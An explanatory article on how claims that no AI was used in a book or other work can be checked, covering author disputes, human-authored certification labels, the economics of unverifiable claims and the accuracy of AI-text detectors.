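# Verifying a Claim That No AI Was Used

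## What a claim of no AI use asserts, and what evidence can do for it

A claim of no AI use is a statement that someone made a work or carried out a task without artificial intelligence. Novelists make such claims to publishers and readers, scientific reviewers make them to journals, companies make them to customers, and governments could make them to one another under a treaty. These are negative claims, meaning they state that something did not happen or is not present. Demand for them grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and made software that writes fluent prose widely available. In 2026, at least three novelists lost a publisher, an agent or a place on a prize list in disputes over AI use. A finished text usually doesn't show how it was produced, so anyone who doubts a claim has to work out exactly what the claimant said and then look for other evidence.

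### Five things a checkable claim must fix

Suppose a novel has the line "No AI was used in this book" on its copyright page. While planning the story, the novelist asked a chatbot for ideas and used the plot it suggested. A grammar checker built on a language model later changed several hundred sentences. The publisher sent the manuscript to a freelance editor, and nobody asked what software the editor uses. The novelist typed every chapter and may sincerely believe the line. Whether it is true depends on five things it doesn't specify.

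What a claim of no AI use asserts depends partly on who is making it and on whose behalf. "No AI was used" doesn't specify whose work it covers. A novelist knows what they did themselves, but can vouch for their editor only at second hand. In 2026, the publisher Hachette dropped Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* shortly before its planned American release in April. According to Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026), Ballard said that the writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used generative AI without telling her. If so, she could truthfully say "I did not use AI", but not "no AI was used". The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* reports a test by the head of Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, which suggested that AI had generated 78% of the text. Even if that figure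 is exactly right, it doesn't contradict Ballard's account, because a test of the words cannot show who put them there.

The claim must also name the work or activity it covers. A book has a text, a cover, a blurb and perhaps a translation, often made by different people, so a novelist's claim about the chapters does not cover the advertising. Publishers Weekly notes that Hachette itself uses AI for tasks it classes as "operational", including short marketing texts.

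A claim of no AI use also depends on which tools count as AI. The term may cover only chatbots, or it may include grammar checkers, autocomplete, machine translation and the summaries that search engines now place above their results. The labels on the market differ in which of these tools they count as AI, and a reader who sees only the word "AI" cannot tell which ones are included.

The uses a claim covers matter at least as much. Philippe Jaenada won the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, in November 2026, and named three ways he had used AI on the radio the next day. Blick's *Philippe Jaenada assume avoir utilisé l'IA pour «L'Inconnue du quai de Javel»* (2026) reports that he had put one sentence written entirely by ChatGPT into the novel to play with the reader, asked the chatbot about a technical detail to make fun of its absurd answers, and used it for technical research.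 A ban on AI-generated text, meaning text that a model composed, would cover the one sentence but not the research. It also wouldn't cover AI-polished text, which a person wrote and a model reworded, unless the ban said otherwise.

Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, describes such differences by grading a passage on several separate scales. "Form" runs from F0, no changes to the wording, to F4, a restructuring of the whole. "Generation" runs from G0, fully human-authored, to G5, the output of a multi-step automated process. "Intent" records what the AI was for, and its top level, I4, covers help with ideas and framing, which can shape a work even if a person rewrites every sentence. A chapter of the invented novel might score F2 for its corrected grammar, I4 for its borrowed plot and still G0 for its prose. The novelist could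 cite the G0, and an accuser could cite the other two grades. The scales show how much a yes-or-no statement leaves out, but Xexéo intends them for honest disclosure and offers no way to check the grades.

Finally, a claim of no AI use may leave unclear whether the period it covers begins with the first notes or the first draft, and whether it ends at delivery or at printing. The period matters even more when a company promises to avoid AI, because the promise covers a future that nobody can inspect yet. A date can occasionally settle a case by itself. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, treats books published before ChatGPT as free of text from models like it, which is reasonable for nearly all of them.

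With all five filled in, the copyright page might read, "From the first notes in January 2025 to the final proofs in March 2026, neither the author nor the editor used a generative model to write or reword any sentence of this novel." This is a much better claim, though a worse advertisement. It is false for the invented novel because the grammar checker reworded sentences. Without the words "or reword", it would be true of the author but still unsettled for the editor, so an investigator would know to ask the editor.

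### Why the buyer cannot tell

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are search goods because a shopper can inspect them before paying, and wine is an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not know even after using them. The usual examples are repairs and medical treatment, where the seller also tells the customer what is needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers still worry after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

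A book sold as free of AI is a simpler case, because the buyer knows what to ask for but cannot tell whether they got it. *Contesting fake news* (2025), a paper on markets for news, uses the term "label credence goods" for products with attributes that stay hidden even after consumption. Organic food is a familiar comparison.

Dibia's review of earlier experiments suggests that most readers cannot tell whether AI was used, even when they read attentively. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people who judged whether a self-description came from a person or a machine were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Training raised accuracy to only about 55% in another study. People who use language models daily for writing do far better, at least with non-fiction. But even a skilled reader who suspects that a novel was written with AI has no second source to check the guess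 against.

Liking a work is also a poor guide to whether a human made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of how people judge pictures, found that when pictures are unlabelled, people tend to attribute the ones they like to humans, regardless of the actual source. Respondents who mainly looked for technical errors showed this tendency as strongly as the others, though the study had removed obvious defects from the AI-made pictures, which made their method harder to use. A customer who likes a work is therefore inclined to believe a label saying no AI was used, for a reason unrelated to whether the label is true.

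Customer reviews do not solve the problem either, though they often do for restaurants and hotels. Dibia analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. The book that drew the most suspicion kept an average of 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews cited AI authorship. Some reviewers had concrete grounds, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, and shoppers cannot easily tell the two apart.

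Buyers of credence goods therefore look to someone other than the seller. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes the economist Cathy Wessells as saying that consumers may rely on a producer's claims but generally trust an independent third party more. But a certifier, an organisation that vouches for someone else's claim, did not watch the novelist write either, so it also needs evidence.

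### Proof and probability

It is possible to prove a negative when the place to search is small and the thing sought is easy to see. A supervisor can establish that there is no telephone on a bare desk by looking at the desk. It is much harder to confirm that an author never consulted a chatbot for a novel written over two years, on three devices and with the help of several people. One saved conversation with a chatbot would refute the claim, but to confirm it with certainty, an investigator would have to account for every hour in which such a conversation could have taken place.

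Accused authors face this asymmetry. Rachel Noorda, a researcher on the book industry, asked in Publishers Weekly how authors who have not used AI will prove that their writing is human. The Québec novelist Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* fell out of contention for the Goncourt over allegations of AI use and plagiarism. In October 2026 Orélien gave up compiling evidence that no AI was involved, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). That decision alone shows little, because an author who had used AI might give up, and so might an honest one who had kept no records.

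Evidence can still make a negative claim probable. A search that finds nothing supports the claim to the extent that it would have detected AI use if there had been any. Finding nothing in the author's account with one chatbot company is weak support, because the author could have opened a second account. Watching the author write is strong support, but only for the hours watched. Specifying the five parts of a claim also helps, because each part narrows what a search has to cover.

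### Four places to look

Evidence can come from the finished work, from the process of making it, from the people who supplied parts of it, or from a promise that has serious consequences if broken.

The great advantage of the finished work as evidence is that anyone with a copy can examine it. A detector, software that judges from a finished work whether AI made it, needs no cooperation from the author. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reported that all eight novels then in the running for the Goncourt went through Pangram's detector in October 2026. Such a test examines the wording, so it can't detect AI use when an author takes a plot from a chatbot and writes the prose unaided. A single borrowed sentence like Jaenada's is also very hard to detect in a long novel.

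Evidence about the process consists of records that accumulate during the work, such as drafts, notes, keystroke logs and signed camera data. The author usually holds these records, so they are richest where the author expected to need them. They can also count against the author's claim. On 21 October 2026, Orélien's publisher, Boréal, announced that it had found traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's working files (the information that software stores about a document) and broke with the author, according to Fabris (2026) in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*. Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, points out that the traces do not establish precisely what the AI did. They might count against "no AI tool touched these files" but leave "no AI composed these sentences" undecided.

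Drafts have a similar weakness when they are offered in defence. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose novel *Wild Horse Country* came under suspicion in November 2026, denies using AI and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to demonstrate it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. In a letter included in a newsletter story that Kathleen Schmidt reposted, her agent mentions eleven drafts, a notebook of plans, a categorical spoken denial and a contract clause against AI. The agent still saw a significant question mark over the book after Pangram's detector flagged it. Eleven drafts are good evidence that the text went through eleven stages, but how much they reveal about who or what produced each stage depends on how closely spaced they are and whether anyone but the author recorded them. Xexéo's traceability scale makes the same distinction,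 ranking informal notes near the bottom, full logs with intermediate versions higher, and records that an outsider can verify independently at the top.

Suppliers are the third place to look, and the one claimants most easily forget. The publisher Tor withdrew the cover of Ilona Andrews's *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* after confirming that the art contained generative AI. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that both the author's contract and the contract for the art had banned it. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Neither contract prevented the breach, which was discovered after two artists unconnected to the book raised the alarm in Instagram comments. Andrews now plans to request the project files for all commissioned art, which would serve as process records from the supplier.

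The last source is the promise itself. Hachette requires authors to disclose whether they used AI, and Futurism's *Plot Twist* infers that the publisher regarded the suspected use in *Shy Girl* as a breach of contract as well as of its principles. A signed statement is some evidence even when nobody checks it, because some people will not sign a lie and others fear the consequences. That fear depends on the chance of discovery. If a false claim brings in 10,000 euros and the liar has a 5% chance of exposure, a penalty below 200,000 euros leaves a liar who considers only the money better off on average. Conscience may not make up for weak penalties. In an economic model in Streb and Torrens's *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* (2012), the presence of honest sellers makes trade more likely only under a further condition, which they call traceability. RTL's headline about the Orélien affair,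 *Tout repose sur la confiance avec l'auteur* (2026), sums up the industry's position that everything rests on trust in the author. Penalties can add to that trust only if one of the other three sources has a fair chance of exposing a lie.

### Exchanging the negative for a positive

A claimant can sometimes avoid the hard search by making a positive claim instead, such as "This person wrote this chapter in this room on Tuesday, on a computer without a network connection, while a supervisor watched." A witness can confirm each element as it happens. If the claim is true, it follows that no chatbot composed the chapter, and nobody has to investigate everything the author did that year. Supervised examinations have always worked this way. The examiner watches the candidate write the essay instead of trying to show that nobody else wrote it.

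Replacing the original claim with a positive one has drawbacks. The positive claim still depends on a few small negatives: the candidate had no hidden phone, the computer had no model installed on it, and the candidate had not memorised a text from elsewhere. These are far easier to check than the original claim because they concern one room on one day. But supervision covers only the writing, so it would miss the plot of the invented novel, since an author can bring an idea into the room. Supervision also has to be in place from the start, which rules it out for a book that already exists, and few novelists would agree to two years of it.

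Weaker positive claims are easier to support. An illustrator can say "I built this picture up in these layers, in this order" and hand over the layered file, which gives a doubter something definite to examine. Andrews intends to ask for roughly this.

### What a clean result is worth

Most checks fall well short of a supervised room, and it helps to calculate how much they change. Call it a clean result when a check finds no sign of a violation. The probability that a claim is true after a clean result is

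P(true, given a clean result) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

Here p is the share of claimants who are honest, meaning that their claims are true. The false positive rate, f, is the share of honest claimants the check flags, and the detection rate, d, is the share of dishonest claimants it flags. The numerator counts the honest claimants who pass, and the denominator counts all claimants who pass.

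Suppose 100 novelists claim to have used no AI, 80 of them truthfully (p = 0.8), and the check never flags an honest author (f = 0). If the check catches half of the false claims (d = 0.5), ten of them pass along with the 80 true ones, and the probability that a passing claim is true is 80/90, or 0.89. If the check catches 97%, fewer than one false claim passes on average and the probability rises to 0.99. If it catches none, the probability stays at 0.8.

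That last case is more common than it seems, because d depends on what the claim covers. A detector may reliably recognise whole chapters written by a chatbot but have a detection rate near zero for a plot borrowed from one. A clean result then strongly supports the claim that no model composed the text, but adds almost nothing to the broader claim that no AI was used. Anyone who quotes a detection rate therefore has to specify which violation it applies to.

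The starting value p is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which claims are false. It can also change. If a no-AI label lets sellers charge more and the check behind it is weak, the label will attract people with false claims, and p will fall. With p at 0.5 instead of 0.8, a claim that passes the check that catches half of the violations has only a 0.67 probability of being true.

False positives barely affect the value of a clean result, but they matter a great deal to the authors wrongly flagged. If the check in the example wrongly flags 5% of honest authors, it flags four honest novelists along with the ten dishonest ones, so more than a quarter of the accused are innocent. If only one claimant in a hundred were dishonest, the same check would flag about ten honest authors for every dishonest one. A flag is therefore a reason to look at other evidence, and how strong a reason depends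 on how common cheating is.

Further checks help if they fail for different reasons. If two independent checks each catch half of the violations, together they catch three quarters, which raises the 0.89 in the example to 0.94. Two detectors that look for the same features in the same text are unlikely to be independent, but a detector and a review of drafts are closer to independent.

### How many checks are enough

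A publisher with thousands of titles, or a journal with thousands of reviews, cannot examine every one closely. It can draw some at random. If a share v of all the items are violations, the probability that n random checks find at least one is

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − v)^n

The term (1 − v) is the chance that a randomly chosen item has no violation, and (1 − v)^n is the chance that all n items have none. If 2% of items have violations, 50 checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 149 checks have a 95% chance. If only 1% do, a 95% chance requires 299 checks, about twice as many.

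The formula assumes that the stock of items is large, that the draw is random, and that examiners recognise every violation they check. If they recognise only half, v must be halved, and a violation rate of 2% again requires 299 checks. The formula also no longer applies if the publisher chooses which titles to hand over, or learns which were chosen early enough to remove or hide any violations.

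If all 149 items are in order, the examiner can say that a violation rate of 2% or more would have produced that result at most one time in twenty. This is useful to know about a publisher's list as a whole, but the list could still contain many violations. At a rate just under 2%, a list of 5,000 titles would have nearly 100. A sample of this size is also likely to miss a rare violation. If a chatbot wrote one sentence of a 10,000-sentence novel, an examiner who draws 149 sentences at random has about a 1.5% chance of finding it.

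## Labels that rest on the author's word

Most labels for books written without AI rely on self-certification, in which the author signs a statement and the label's owner accepts it without an independent check. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched one such label, Human Authored, for its members in January 2025 and had opened it to other authors by March 2026. The UK's Society of Authors launched its own version that month, and the Writers' Union of Canada followed in November.

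The schemes are still small. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reported in March 2026 that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles with the Guild. In *Human Authored*, Louise Dillon (2026) counted over 1,400 authors and more than 2,000 books in the British scheme by September. In Canada, nearly 100 authors had registered by the morning after launch.

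### How an author registers a book

An author who wants the American mark first opens an account. The Authors Guild verified its members' identities when they joined, but everyone else must go through Veriff, an outside identity-checking company, and pay $10 for each title. The author then enters the book's details and signs a licence agreement for that title, warranting that humans wrote the text. The Guild issues a logo and a registration number, and lists the book in a public database. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, every co-author must sign, and a new edition with a significant amount of new text needs a new registration. The Guild limits each author to ten titles a year unless it gives special permission.

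The identity check establishes who signed, which would matter in court and makes it harder to register books under invented names. The database lets a shopper confirm that the Guild licensed the logo for a particular book. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* page describes the database as a place to "verify a book's human origins", but a search can only confirm that someone registered the book. The Guild does not examine manuscripts for signs of AI because it knows of no truly reliable test, though it may adopt one later.

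An author who registers a book with AI-generated text breaches the licence, infringes the mark and may be liable for consumer fraud. Printing the logo without a licence also infringes the mark. A copied logo is easy to catch because the book is missing from the database. A book registered with a false declaration has a valid number and looks the same as a truthfully registered one. The Guild cannot enforce its mark against someone who prints only the words "Human Authored", because the protection covers the logo.

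The British and Canadian schemes admit only members of the organisations that run them, and only books published since 2020. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* page asks for a title, publisher, year, book number, cover image and short description, none of which shows how the author wrote the book. Authors who are unsure whether their book qualifies have to decide for themselves. The Union's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that the Union cannot advise on individual works, and that the author is making a legal declaration based on knowledge of their own process.

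### Where the labels draw the line

The Guild's definition allows a "de minimis" (very small) amount of AI text, and the FAQ treats every change made with a grammar or spelling tool as de minimis. For heavier editing, the FAQ suggests asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim a share of the copyright. An author who used a chatbot to edit a whole manuscript might need a copyright lawyer to find out whether the book qualifies.

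Using AI for planning has caused more argument. The original terms allowed AI for research, brainstorming, outlining and anything else short of generating text, which Literary Hub's James Folta called disappointing. After authors raised concerns, the Authors Guild accepted that a detailed AI outline could replace human creativity, and it removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition. *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* gives the new wording, which doesn't mention planning. The FAQ quotes this wording but still permits outlining and brainstorming with AI if the use is "merely preparatory", so the change seems to have made little practical difference.

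In Canada, the Union's page offers consumers assurance that an author wrote the book "without the use of generative artificial intelligence", but the definition further down the same page allows generative AI for research, brainstorming and outlining. An honest registration could therefore mislead a reader who takes the assurance literally.

Books By People, a British company that certifies books through their publishers, has a narrower definition. As Rare Book Monthly quotes it, structure, voice and character development must originate from the author, and any AI use must be for spelling or formatting.

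| Use of AI | Authors Guild | Writers' Union of Canada | Books By People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Allowed | Allowed | Not among the permitted uses |
| Brainstorming and outlining | Allowed if preparatory | Allowed | Structure and characters must come from the author |
| Grammar correction | Allowed | Allowed | Spelling and formatting only |
| Small amounts of generated text | Allowed if trifling | No exception | No "meaningful content" |

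The hypothetical novel from the previous section, with its borrowed plot and several hundred machine-corrected sentences, could probably carry the American or Canadian logo, as long as the freelance editor had not used AI to rewrite it. Its plot would disqualify it under the Books By People definition. Not by AI, a badge for many kinds of creative work, requires that a person make at least 90% of the work. If that share is measured in words, a machine could write 10,000 words of a 100,000-word novel and the novel would still qualify.

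### Labels that involve a check

Jess Weatherbed counted at least 12 competing labels in an April 2026 report for The Verge, which also appears on Daily AI News as *Really, you made this without AI?*. Some are free downloads. The only condition for using the human-made.it label is that the work is human-made, and the maker judges that. Most of the services Weatherbed looked at ask creators to show sketches or drafts to a human auditor, which she considers laborious but the most reliable method available. Proof I Did It stores its certificates on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. This protects the certificates from tampering but also preserves any mistakes the service made.

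Books By People is one of the services that examine how a work was made. A publisher joins as a member, answers a questionnaire about its AI policies and registers its titles. Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a "short review" of each title that covers accounts of the book's creation, the history of the manuscript and "signature analysis". Its representative Dennys told Publishers Weekly (2025) that the company decided against detectors because they make mistakes and people can deceive them. The manuscript history is the most promising part of the review, since it could contradict a false account. The company also points out that the UK's Intellectual Property Office approved its regulations, but that approval covers the scheme's rules and doesn't measure how many false claims a short review would catch.

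In April 2026, Proudly Human certified the podcasts, training and books of a company called Manager Tools. Proudly Human (2026) calls its mark the only global one that verifies human-created work in multiple industries. Weatherbed writes that the verification behind such broad labels can be as questionable as the labelling of AI content, though she doesn't describe Proudly Human's procedure. Proudly Human's chief executive, Trevor Woods, told her that the company cannot stop people from displaying the mark fraudulently but makes the mark easy for consumers to verify. Like the Guild's database, this helps consumers spot a copied logo.

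Other schemes run a detector. Verify My Writing uses Pangram's software to score a text from 0 to 100 and offers a "certified human written" seal for scores of 95 or more. The seal can be no more reliable than the detector, which, like any test of wording, would miss a plot taken from a chatbot. The company also sells the seal to the same writers whose work it judges.

MadeByHumans, which the British trade publication Press Gazette introduced in November 2026, combines several detectors with editorial checks. It scans articles and images before publication, and an editor must review anything it flags before overriding the warning. Articles that pass can carry a badge linked to a certificate. Press Gazette believes it is the first news outlet to be independently verified as human-made, but it owns half of the venture behind the system, and its paywall supplier, Flip-Pay, owns the other half.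 *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which was drafted with AI and edited by a journalist, notes the lack of error rates and of any separate outside audit. The records of each check could still help an editor investigate a later complaint.

Master Book Builders, a publishing-services firm, is even closer to the authors it certifies, because they are its clients. It argues that it can verify their manuscripts because it works with the authors throughout publication. It may well know more about those books than a distant certifier would, but it also has a reason not to accuse a paying client. Organic certification has a similar conflict of interest.

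### The dispute over the honour system

Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry and belongs to the Authors Guild, argued in March 2026 that certification without independent verification is not meaningful. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who hide some AI use or sincerely think their use is acceptable. After talking to small presses that run their authors' work through Pangram, she had a hunch that the share of nonfiction works with some AI-generated or AI-assisted text was approaching 25 to 50%. That figure includes assistance that the Guild's rules may permit. But if the true share is anywhere near it, many authors would have to decide for themselves what counts as "de minimis", and some would interpret the term generously.

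Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that members had asked for the mark because neither Congress nor Amazon had given readers a way to identify AI-generated books. Amazon requires authors to disclose such content but does not publish the disclosures. In her experience, most authors are honest and worry about liability, and few would risk hundreds of thousands of dollars for a certificate they don't need. She also argued that licence agreements are the standard way to enforce a trademark, and that much of the economy depends on enforceable promises. The Guild's FAQ compares the arrangement to book contracts, in which authors warrant that their work is original and publishers rely on the authors' liability if it isn't.

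The comparison with book contracts works up to a point. A signed warranty has legal force, so it is more than an honour system. But a plagiarised book can be compared with the original, whose author has reason to complain, while AI-generated text usually has neither an original nor a wronged author. Rasenberger also likens the mark to labels such as "gluten free", though a laboratory can test a loaf for gluten. Her examples show that licensing is a normal way to control the use of a mark, but not how the Guild would learn that a licensed author had lied.

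In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, John Degen (2026) rejects the demand for absolute proof. He worked on the Canadian programme and registered his own mystery novel, *Seldom Seen Road*, with the British one. He has years of drafts that support his declaration, but he has no interest in a contest to prove that he is human. He sees the logo as a promise to the reader. He also objects to people secretly feeding other writers' work into detectors without permission, and says that much of this early effort has targeted emerging authors of colour.

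Degen is right that demands for proof can harm innocent people, and a promise from a writer with a reputation to lose deserves some trust. But many authors whom the reader knows nothing about make the same promise when they use the logo. The Union also advertises the logo to readers as trustworthy, which goes further than saying that its members have given their word. Friedman's objection applies to that larger claim, even if Degen keeps his promise.

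### What a false registration risks

The earlier comparison of a liar's gain with the expected penalty offers a way to test Rasenberger's argument from liability. In money terms, a false registration pays if

G > q × S

where G is the gain from the mark, q is the chance of incurring the sanction and S is its size. Take a liability of $200,000, in line with Rasenberger's "hundreds of thousands", and suppose that the mark would bring in $2,000 of extra sales. A 1% chance of paying is enough to cancel the gain.

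An author pays the penalty only if someone reports the false registration and the Guild can prove the case and sues successfully. Suppose that someone reports one false registration in ten, that the Guild can prove one reported case in five, and that it sues successfully in one provable case in four. Then q is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.5%, and the expected penalty is $1,000, half of the gain. If the Guild sued successfully in every case it could prove, the expected penalty would rise to $4,000 and lying would no longer pay. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones, but they show that the expected penalty can be small even when the penalty itself is large.

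The Guild's budget makes the last of those rates especially doubtful. Rasenberger writes that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no money set aside for litigation. Even if the entire $10 fee went to lawyers, it would take 10,000 paid registrations to fund one $100,000 case. The Guild had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026, and its members register free. It could recover some costs by winning, and one well-publicised victory might deter many other authors. It also plans cheaper measures, such as sending warning letters and asking Amazon to remove books.

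Neither the FAQ nor Rasenberger's reply names an author who has lost the mark or paid damages for a false registration. *Should we label books as written by humans?* (Waring, 2026) presents the British label as a safeguard against cases like *Shy Girl*, but in that case the publisher, Hachette, imposed the sanction. A publisher can cancel a book without winning a lawsuit, so its threat is more credible than the Guild's. However, authors whose contracts forbid AI already face that threat, so the label adds little to it. Woods says that Proudly Human will sue an identified bad actor who refuses to stop using its mark, but someone who expects a warning first can use the mark until the warning arrives.

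Musicians have begun to use a similar "Human-First" label. In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the music company HeartMuLa, suggests that the companies that distribute songs to streaming services ask detailed questions about AI when an artist uploads a release. A false answer would breach the distributor's terms, and the artist could lose their account. Closing an account costs the distributor far less than a lawsuit, so q could be higher even though S is smaller. Hypebot's *Human First Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* replies that distributors would still need investigations, appeals and perhaps litigation, and that a rejected artist could move to a competitor.

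Zhu also warns that a more valuable label tempts more people to lie. If the Guild's mark brought in $20,000 in extra sales instead of $2,000, the chance of having to pay the $200,000 would need to exceed 10% to deter someone who considers only the money.

### What readers can infer from a label, or its absence

How much an unchecked signature tells readers depends on how much more willing honest authors are to sign than dishonest ones. The probability that a labelled book meets the label's definition is

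P(true, given the label) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

where p is the share of all books that meet the definition, a is the share of those books whose authors register them, and b is the share of the other books whose authors register them. If p is 0.8, a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the probability is 0.95. If fear of liability deters nobody and both groups register equally often, it stays at 0.8. Rasenberger expects b to be low because authors fear liability. Friedman's worry about authors who excuse their own AI use is a reason to expect b to be closer to a, since people who believe they are telling the truth have little to fear from signing.

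By the same arithmetic, labels may hurt honest authors who don't have one. Friedman quotes an author who asked whether shoppers would assume that every unlabelled book came from AI. With the first set of numbers, the probability that an unlabelled book meets the definition drops from 0.8 to 0.69. Some honest authors cannot get a label, because the Canadian scheme excludes co-authored books and both the Canadian and British schemes exclude non-members. At present the effect should be tiny, because so few books carry a label. If authors registered only 1% of the qualifying books and 0.2% of the others, the probability for an unlabelled book would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point.

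Austrian publishers told the news agency APA that a blanket "AI-free" sticker was unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Belgian publishers are still considering a no-AI mark. Disclosure in a contract avoids a single yes-or-no answer for research, grammar correction and generated chapters. It still depends on the author's honesty, and a disclosure made only to the publisher does not inform the reader.

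### Whether buyers pay more

Friedman wrote in March 2026 that no studies showed that books with a human-authorship certificate had a higher market value, and that publishers did not seem eager to certify their books. She quoted her copyeditor, a keen fiction reader, who would "absolutely value" a signal that a book was written entirely by a human, but wanted it to mean more than passing a simple test. The founder of Verify My Writing told Friedman that writers buy its seal out of pride and to stand out in the market. Neither remark shows that a label increases sales. Zhu quotes a claim that musicians who openly call their work human-made are gaining ground, but gives no sales figures to support it.

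Surveys of what people want may not settle the matter either. Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* reports that almost everyone wants labels on at least some AI content, but warns that audiences may respond differently when they get them. Weatherbed cites the romance author Coral Hart, who told The New York Times that she earned six figures after producing more than 200 AI-generated novels in a year. Hart puts no AI label on them because she fears the stigma would damage her business. Her decision suggests that admitting to AI use could reduce an author's sales, but a reader who avoids books labelled as AI-generated won't necessarily pay extra for one with a human-authored logo.

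## Testing finished work for signs of AI

In 2023 few specialists would have disagreed with the Authors Guild's view that no test for AI text is truly reliable. Detectors have since become very good at recognising English prose written by a model, but they are less reliable when a person and a model share the work, as in the hypothetical novel whose writer took the plot from a model and used one to correct the sentences.

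### How text detectors work

One method measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. A chatbot writes by choosing mostly from the likelier words, so its text tends to look predictable when a similar model reads it back. For a text of N words, the usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

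Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first word, p₂ the second, and so on. If the four words of a phrase have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the phrase's perplexity is about 2.8. If the last word's probability is instead 1/1,000, the perplexity is about 11. People choose surprising words more often than chatbots do, so low perplexity suggests that a chatbot wrote the text.

People write predictable prose too, especially in legal notices or in a language they are still learning. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers. Later methods are designed to allow for how predictable the subject itself is. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, compares the probability of the words in the text with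 that of other words a language model might have put in their place. Such methods need no training on examples, only a threshold score above which a text counts as AI-written.

The other main method is to train a classifier. The developer collects documents written by people and has language models write a counterpart to each one, on the same subject and at about the same length. The developer then trains a neural network to tell the two sets apart. Because both texts in a pair share a subject, the network has to rely on wording and structure. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero use very large collections of such pairs, and Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, credit them with substantially improving the detection of fully AI-generated text. Pangram's developers also trained a version to estimate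 how heavily a model had edited a text, based on how much AI-edited copies differed from the human drafts.

Another method is to paste a text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. In a recent test on prose, the best models of late 2026 were right about 94% of the time. Researchers long dismissed this method as unreliable, with good reason, since OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right only 55% of the time on the same documents.

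### Who wrote the words and who had the ideas

That test comes from *Frontier models need only one text*, which Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues published on 1 December 2026. They gave each model one document at a time, with a fixed prompt and no web access. The model estimated AI's share of the prose (the words) and, separately, of the ideas (what the author decided to say, such as the claims, the events and their organisation). A share of one half or more counted as AI.

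The full experiment covered 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. The table gives the accuracy of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the best models in the experiment, for each combination of ideas and prose.

| Source of the ideas | Source of the prose | Documents | Accuracy on prose | Accuracy on ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 11,689 | 99.7% | 99.9% |
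| Model | Model | 16,149 | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Person | Model | 8,539 | 81.3% | 98.0% |
| Model | Person | 50 | 100% | 62.0% |

Pangram 4.1, the company's current detector, recognised 96.7% of the fully AI-generated texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English documents written by people, and Carbon flagged one. By the sampling formula given earlier, a true false positive rate of about 0.03% would produce at least one false alarm in a set of this size 95% of the time, so Pangram's rate is probably below that. The full collection also includes 657 essays by learners of English, a kind of writing on which older detectors did badly.

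This false positive rate applies only to English. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 human documents, including all the non-English ones, because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them. Recent writing is also harder to judge. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Nobody has an independent record of who wrote these articles, so either detector could be wrong.

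The third row of the table matters most to anyone who claims not to have used AI for rewording. Carbon labelled the prose human in nearly a fifth of the texts that a model had written or reworded from a person's ideas. Some of those misses are understandable, because the experiment counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words. A reader might well call such a text human, but its author could not truthfully claim that no AI was used.

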